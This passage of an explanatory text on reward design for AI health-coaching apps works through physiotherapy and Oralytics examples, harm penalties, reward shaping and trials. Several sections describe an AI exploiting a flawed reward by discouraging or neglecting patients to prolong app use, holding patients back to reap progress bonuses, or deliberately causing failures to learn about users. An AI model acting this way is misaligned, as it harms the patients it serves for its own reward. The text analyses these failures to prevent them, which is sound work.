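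The safe factor caused fewer needless interventions than e^(−k), and its advantage was larger for more impatient people. For people who were already patient, e^(−k) did slightly better. Fixing the discount factor at the safe value worked better than learning it from behaviour, though this advantage shrank as the goal became more distant. Every episode began in a state where the best policy intervenes, which favours methods that intervene readily.

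The case for erring in this direction depends on needless messages being harmless. In these simulations, an intervention could only make people more patient. But for the patients at s2 whom the message irritates, a needless message creates a one in ten chance of quitting. An AI that underestimates people's patience also sends needless messages mainly to those just past their threshold, who are the easiest to push back below it.

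### Two reasons for the same behaviour

More observation doesn't always correct a wrong model, because people can behave identically for different reasons. In Nofshin's example, one person cares little about the future and another places little value on the goal, but in a single environment both avoid the work.

The original patient has a discount factor of 0.6 and values recovery at 10. Suppose another patient has a discount factor of 0.95 and values recovery at 4.5, with everything else the same. This second patient values pursuing recovery at 1.01 from s2 and −0.04 from s1, compared with 0.66 for giving up. Both patients therefore abstain at s0 and s1 and work from s2 onward, so the AI can't tell which one it has, however long it watches them on this chain.

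The difference matters when the AI intervenes. Raising the original patient's discount factor to 0.8 gets them to work at s1. No increase would be enough for the second patient, because even without discounting, recovery is worth only 0.5 to them after subtracting the effort of four sessions, while quitting is worth 1. A badge that halves the burden gets both patients to work at s1, so an AI that can award one doesn't need to know why a patient is reluctant.

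Behaviour in a second environment can distinguish the two patients. If the exercises were half as burdensome throughout, the second patient would work from s0, while the original one would still abstain there. Nofshin notes that combining several environments helps in this way, but that choosing which to show a person is a difficult search problem.

A similar ambiguity arises when a person may be misreading their results. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns which succeeds most often. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, but the person mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. They then experience a success rate of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, and choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the option succeeded 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the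 choices can never distinguish these two people. In their simulations, classifiers trained on thousands of choice sequences were right half the time, no better than guessing. An observer who also saw the real results could tell the two people apart.

For confirmation bias, in which people discount failures more when they expect success, the AI can use another test. It can make an option fail on purpose and see whether the person abandons it. In simulation, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to distinguish biased from unbiased people at least 90% of the time.

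The test doesn't work for every kind of bias, and it also obstructs the person. An AI rewarded for learning about people could therefore have reason to set someone back deliberately. Biechy and colleagues warn that so many failures would cause frustration, loss of trust or abandonment, and they say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Sometimes a gentler experiment is possible. Here, easier exercises would tell the two patients apart without making either of them fail.

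## Choosing and checking an assistance objective

The designer of a physiotherapy app must choose a reward and a discount factor before the app sends its first message, without knowing how each patient will react. The steps below follow the order in which these decisions arise, because a safeguard can't undo a mistake in the reward.

### Name the goal and choose a discount factor

The goal should come from the patient, who also needs a way to change or withdraw it. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an older adult who misses a dose of medication. The person may have forgotten, been confused, had side effects or refused the drug, and a reminder suits only someone who forgot. A skipped exercise session is just as ambiguous. An app that treats every missed session as a lack of motivation will push some people towards a goal they have dropped, so an app sometimes has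 to ask for the reason.

The AI also needs to observe whether the patient has reached the goal. Counting completed sessions is easier than measuring how well a shoulder moves, but rewarding the AI for sessions gives it a reason to prolong the programme. A movement test every few weeks gives the AI less feedback, but it measures what the patient asked for.

The model of the patient should include their discount factor, which helps predict whether they will exercise today. The AI's discount factor is a separate choice because, as shown earlier, an AI that shares both the patient's rewards and their discount factor has no reason to help.

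The AI's discount factor has to suit the length of the programme. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 10 for recovery and nothing for quitting, and a single message with a penalty of 1 would get a patient to start and continue until recovery. With a discount factor of 0.9, a recovery 22 steps away is worth 0.98 to the AI, which is less than the penalty, so it doesn't send the message. With 0.99, the message is worthwhile up to 229 steps from recovery. However, a high discount factor makes harm more attractive if the company also rewards the AI for each day of use.

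### Pay for the goal and charge for interventions

The simplest sound reward, used by Nofshin and colleagues, is positive for recovery and negative for quitting, with a penalty for each intervention. For the original patient, any penalty between 0 and about 8.93 gives the same policy, in which the AI encourages the patient at s1 and otherwise stays silent. Above that, the AI stops encouraging the patient at s1. The exact size of the penalty matters more when messages often fail or when the AI can't tell who needs them.

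A flat penalty treats the tenth message of the week like the first, although the tenth is more likely to annoy. Oralytics, an app connected to an electric toothbrush, uses a penalty that depends on recent messages. Twice a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a message encouraging the user to brush well. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward as

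R = Q − C, where Q = min(B − P, 180)

Here B is how many seconds the person brushed and P is how many of those seconds they pressed too hard. The cap of 180 keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. C is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a message,

C = ξ₁ × [B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [Ā > 0.8]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. B̄ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of the past week's 14 decisions in which the algorithm sent a message. Both give more weight to recent decisions. The researchers chose ξ₁ and ξ₂, the sizes of the two penalties, by testing them in simulation.

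The weights shrink by a factor of 13/14 with each step back in time, so the latest decision counts for 11% of the average and the oldest for 4%. Suppose someone has had no messages for a week and then gets one at every decision. After six in a row, Ā is 0.56, and the next message carries the first penalty if the person has been brushing well. After ten in a row, Ā is 0.81, and the next message carries the second penalty regardless of how well they have been brushing. Good brushers reach a penalty sooner because the researchers expected them to lose patience sooner.

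The penalty is needed because the algorithm is a contextual bandit, a simple learner that considers only the immediate reward, like an AI with a discount factor of 0. Without the penalty, it would ignore the possibility that today's message makes next week's less effective. Trella and colleagues chose a bandit because it runs reliably and because they expected too little data to learn a full MDP. They describe C as a crude proxy for the future value lost by sending a message. They still judge the algorithm by Q alone, so they could detect a badly chosen penalty by its effect on brushing.

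Under this reward, the AI has no final recovery to postpone, because the goal is good brushing, twice a day. However, the researchers assumed that a message never makes the next brushing session worse. The small negative effects estimated after good weeks in the trial of medical interns are a reason to test that assumption.

### Reward progress without creating a loop

Bonuses for progress give a learning AI more feedback, but the bonus of 5 in the earlier example made the AI hold the patient back at s4. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

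**F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

to the AI's reward whenever the patient moves from s to s′, where γ is the AI's discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some environments, so a designer who uses one needs further knowledge about the environment.

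For the patient who can slip back, suppose the potential is −5 times the number of steps left to recovery. It is then −10 at s3, −5 at s4 and 0 at recovery.

| What the patient does | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from s3 to s4 | 5 | 0.9 × (−5) + 10 = 5.5 |
| Moves from s4 to recovery | 5 | 0.9 × 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Slips from s4 to s3 | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) + 5 = −4 |

If the AI makes the patient slip back today and they return tomorrow, the shaping reward is −4 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 0.95. Repeating this forever is worth 0.95/0.19 = 5, the same shaping reward the AI gets by letting the patient finish. The comparison therefore depends only on the original reward, under which finishing is worth 9 and the cycle is worth −5.26 because of the messages.

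The same cancellation happens on every path. When we add up the discounted shaping rewards over T steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The starting potential does not depend on what the AI does. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that individual moves in a loop can still bring a positive reward, as the return to s4 does here. The guarantee is that no policy can raise its total by going around the loop.

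The other term, γ^T × Φ(s_T), goes to zero in an endless programme if the potentials are bounded. But a real programme ends, so the potential has to be zero in every end state, including disengagement. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the problem with a choice between two end states that have different rewards and large potentials. Giving all end states the same non-zero potential doesn't solve it, because γ^T still depends on when the programme ends.

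A designer could violate this condition by letting patients who quit keep credit for the sessions they completed. For the original patient, if recovery has a potential of 0 and quitting has a potential above about 16.7, the AI stops helping at s1. If the potential for quitting is above about 31.5, the AI discourages the patient at s2 every day until they quit.

The formula must also use the AI's discount factor. If the designer of the s4 example used the patient's 0.6 by mistake, slipping back would bring −1 and returning would bring 7. The cycle would then be worth 22.6 after message penalties, compared with 14 for letting the patient finish, so the cycle would again be optimal.

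An app may revise its estimate of how far a patient still has to go. Bahrpeyma describes an extension of the theorem that covers such changes in potential, provided the formula uses the old state's potential at the time the patient leaves it and the new state's potential at the time they arrive. But shaping preserves the best policy of the original reward, so if harm is optimal under that reward, it remains optimal after shaping.

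### Penalise harm or ban it

Designers may want a safeguard in case the reward is wrong, or because a message that helps most patients puts off others. One option is a penalty for harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as doing nothing:

harm = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

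Here a is the AI's action, y is the actual outcome, y\* is a possible outcome under the default action, and U is how good an outcome is for the person. The maximum means that only losses count. Counting only gains instead gives the benefit.

They illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate. But half of those killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero.

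Their first theorem is that an action's expected gain over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Messaging everyone in the mixed group of 100 patients described earlier has a benefit of 30 recoveries and a harm of 7.

An ordinary AI's decision depends only on the difference of 23. Richens and colleagues make the AI averse to harm by subtracting λ times the harm from its reward. If the reward counted only recoveries, the AI would message the whole group when 30 > (1 + λ) × 7, that is, when λ is below about 3.3. They also applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%.

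The penalty is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the message. A trial on the group would find that 70% recover without the message and 93% with it. It would find the same rates whether the message helped 30 patients and harmed 7, or helped 23 and harmed none. The penalty therefore depends on a causal model of how individuals react, and errors in that model carry over into the penalty.

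Richens and colleagues argue that some such model is unavoidable. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm. They prove, under mild conditions, that any objective that depends only on what actually happens will favour a strictly harmful action after some change in the environment. This result is weaker for an AI that maximises the person's own expected utility, because no action can have higher expected utility than the one the AI chooses. Its choice can be strictly harmful only if another action has the same expected utility and causes less expected harm.

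A simpler option is to ban any intervention that lowers the chance of recovery, however much reward it would bring. In the mixed group, the AI may still message everyone if the ban applies to the average chance of recovery. But if no individual patient's chance may be lowered, the 30 patients who need the message don't get it unless the AI first observes who skips a session.

A large enough penalty works like a ban, but only if the AI's other rewards are bounded. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this idea in a different setting, where a person must be able to switch an AI off. Nayebi gives the AI five separate objectives, with the ordinary task last, and weights them so that the task can't outweigh the safety objectives. The proof requires the task reward to be bounded.

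### Why a guard does not repair the reward

Suppose the company insists on adding 8 to the AI's reward for each day the original patient uses the app. At s2, letting the patient recover is worth 28.97 to the AI, and discouraging them every day until they quit is worth 34.47. An extra penalty of x for each harmful message applies over an expected 5.26 discounted days, so it stops the discouragement when

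5.26x > 34.47 − 28.97, or x above about 1.05

If the AI leaves the patient alone after one such message, the message lowers the expected number of recoveries by 0.1. A penalty of 1.05 therefore amounts to about 10.5 per lost recovery, slightly more than the AI's reward for a recovery. The necessary penalty also rises with the daily reward, and would be about 6.87 at a reward of 20 a day. A ban works whatever the daily reward, provided the AI's estimates of harm are right.

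At s1, however, the AI still does better to neglect the patient. With the guard in place, staying silent until the patient quits is worth 39.7, compared with 33.1 for helping them. Neither the penalty nor the ban changes this, because both compare an intervention with silence and so never count silence itself as harmful.

Richens and colleagues allow for a different default, such as the standard clinical treatment. If the default at s1 is to send the encouraging message, silence there counts as harm. A penalty of about 1.27 for each departure from the default then makes the AI help at s1 and leave the patient alone at s2. But the designer has to know which message a good clinician would send in every state, and could then program the app to send those messages without giving it an objective.

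Removing the reward for use is the better repair. If the company can't remove it, the reward has to stay below about 4.35 a day for this patient, the level at which neglect begins. A ban is still useful for messages that a designer already knows are discouraging, while a penalty suits cases such as the mixed group, where the same message has both benefits and harms.

### Protect the person's options

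Some researchers would have an AI protect people's ability to act, either instead of their goals or alongside them. Mitelut and colleagues propose weighing agency separately from reward, but acknowledge that evaluating agency for everyone is computationally intractable.

A related idea is empowerment, which measures how many different outcomes a person can bring about through their own actions. It is attractive because the AI doesn't have to know what the person wants. In the chainworld, though, an AI rewarded for keeping the number of reachable states high would have a reason to hold the patient back from recovery. A patient at s2 could be in any of five states three days from now: s2, s3, s4, recovery or disengagement. After recovery only one state remains, because the model ends there. A healed shoulder makes many activities possible, but the AI would count them only if its model included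 them.

Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. Suppose Ann and Ben each need one of a clinic's six free appointments. An AI that maximises only Ann's options reserves all six until she decides, which leaves Ben with none. Researchers usually measure empowerment on a logarithmic scale, on which Ann's six choices count as 2.58 bits. If Ann and Ben had three choices each, they would have 1.58 bits each, or 3.17 in total, so an AI that maximised the sum would divide the appointments equally. Ann would then have three options instead of six, and the AI would need to know that Ben exists to divide them this way.

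Nayebi's framework includes a more cautious term, which penalizes actions that raise or lower how well the AI's world scores on a range of other objectives. If one of those objectives were the patient's chance of recovering unaided, encouragement at s1 would change it from 0 to 1 and discouragement at s2 would change it by only 0.1, so the penalty would fall mainly on the helpful action.

These problems suggest measuring agency rather than maximising it. Ding and colleagues propose measuring whether people keep their agency, and limiting interventions by consent, reversibility and the user's control. For the physiotherapy app, one such measure is whether patients keep exercising when the app is switched off. This would reveal the dependence described earlier.

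### Solve the model from every state

Before any patient uses the app, the designer can compute the AI's best policy and the patient's chance of recovery from each starting state. The table gives the results for the original patient under four objectives. It also gives the chance of recovery without the AI and the highest chance achievable with the available messages.

| Start | No AI | No pay for use | Pay of 5 a day | Pay of 8 a day | Pay of 8 with a ban | Best possible |
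|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the AI with no AI reveals the harm at s2 when the pay is 8. It doesn't reveal the neglect at s1, because the patient there has no chance of recovery without the AI either. The designer needs the last column to detect the neglect. Checking each state separately also matters, because an AI that helped 20 patients and harmed 10 would seem beneficial on average.

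The designer should then vary the assumptions. A reward of 3 a day passes the test above, but neglect begins at about 2.51 a day if the AI's discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, and at about 2.06 if the patient's daily risk of quitting is 0.05 instead of 0.1. An objective that is safe for one patient can fail for another who is less likely to quit, because neglecting that patient brings more days of use.

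Other assumptions to vary are the distance to the goal, how reliably a message works and whether it could have the opposite effect.

Larger models need simulation, and a simulation's quality is limited by its data. For Oralytics, Trella and colleagues built simulated users from an earlier study with 13 participants and 2,188 recorded brushing opportunities. None of the participants had received messages, so the data showed only how people brushed without them, and the researchers had to supply the effects of messages themselves.

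### Randomise in the field

A trial can test those assumptions by randomizing who gets a message. The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 dental patients in Los Angeles. Its algorithm decided whether to send each participant a message 140 times over 70 days (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*). Each time, it calculated a probability of sending the message from its current estimate of the message's benefit, then chose at random with that probability. Because people in similar situations sometimes got a message and sometimes didn't, researchers can compare what they did next.

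Each participant provided too little data for the algorithm to learn about them individually, so it updated one shared model once a week. The researchers chose this approach even though they expected participants to respond differently from one another. As in the mixed group, a message that helps on average may therefore discourage some people.

The trial also exposed problems that could not be found by calculating rewards. The app timed its messages by the brushing times that participants gave at the start, and the trial never updated them. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), which analyses the trial's data, points out that such times can drift away from when people actually brush, so even a well-chosen message could arrive at the wrong time.

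Software faults had similar effects. In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report that early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had messages scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program hadn't waited long enough to collect its decisions. In MiWaves, a trial of a similar system for another health app, a mismatch in the participant list caused one person to receive the decision meant for another.

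Both teams had sorted possible faults by severity and written backup procedures in advance. For example, if Oralytics could not construct a new schedule, it sent each message with a probability of one half. The most serious faults included probabilities outside set limits and an unreasonable number of messages. Neither trial detected either problem. A designer could add the measures used here to such a system, with an alert when patients who were doing well begin to skip sessions after messages.

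Randomising messages shows how a message affects the next brushing session, but is less suited to detecting neglect or harm that builds up over months. To detect those, researchers have to assign some people to the whole app and others to no app, or to an app that sends no messages, and compare how many reach their goal. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised controlled trial as the second phase of Oralytics, starting in spring 2025.

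Large benefits are much easier to detect in such trials than small harms. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting the rise from 70% to 93% in the mixed group would take about 41 patients in each arm, for a total roughly equal to that of the first Oralytics trial. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% would take about 1,370 in each arm. A company could reach that number after release by continuing to withhold messages from a random share of users, but some of those users would miss messages that would have helped them.
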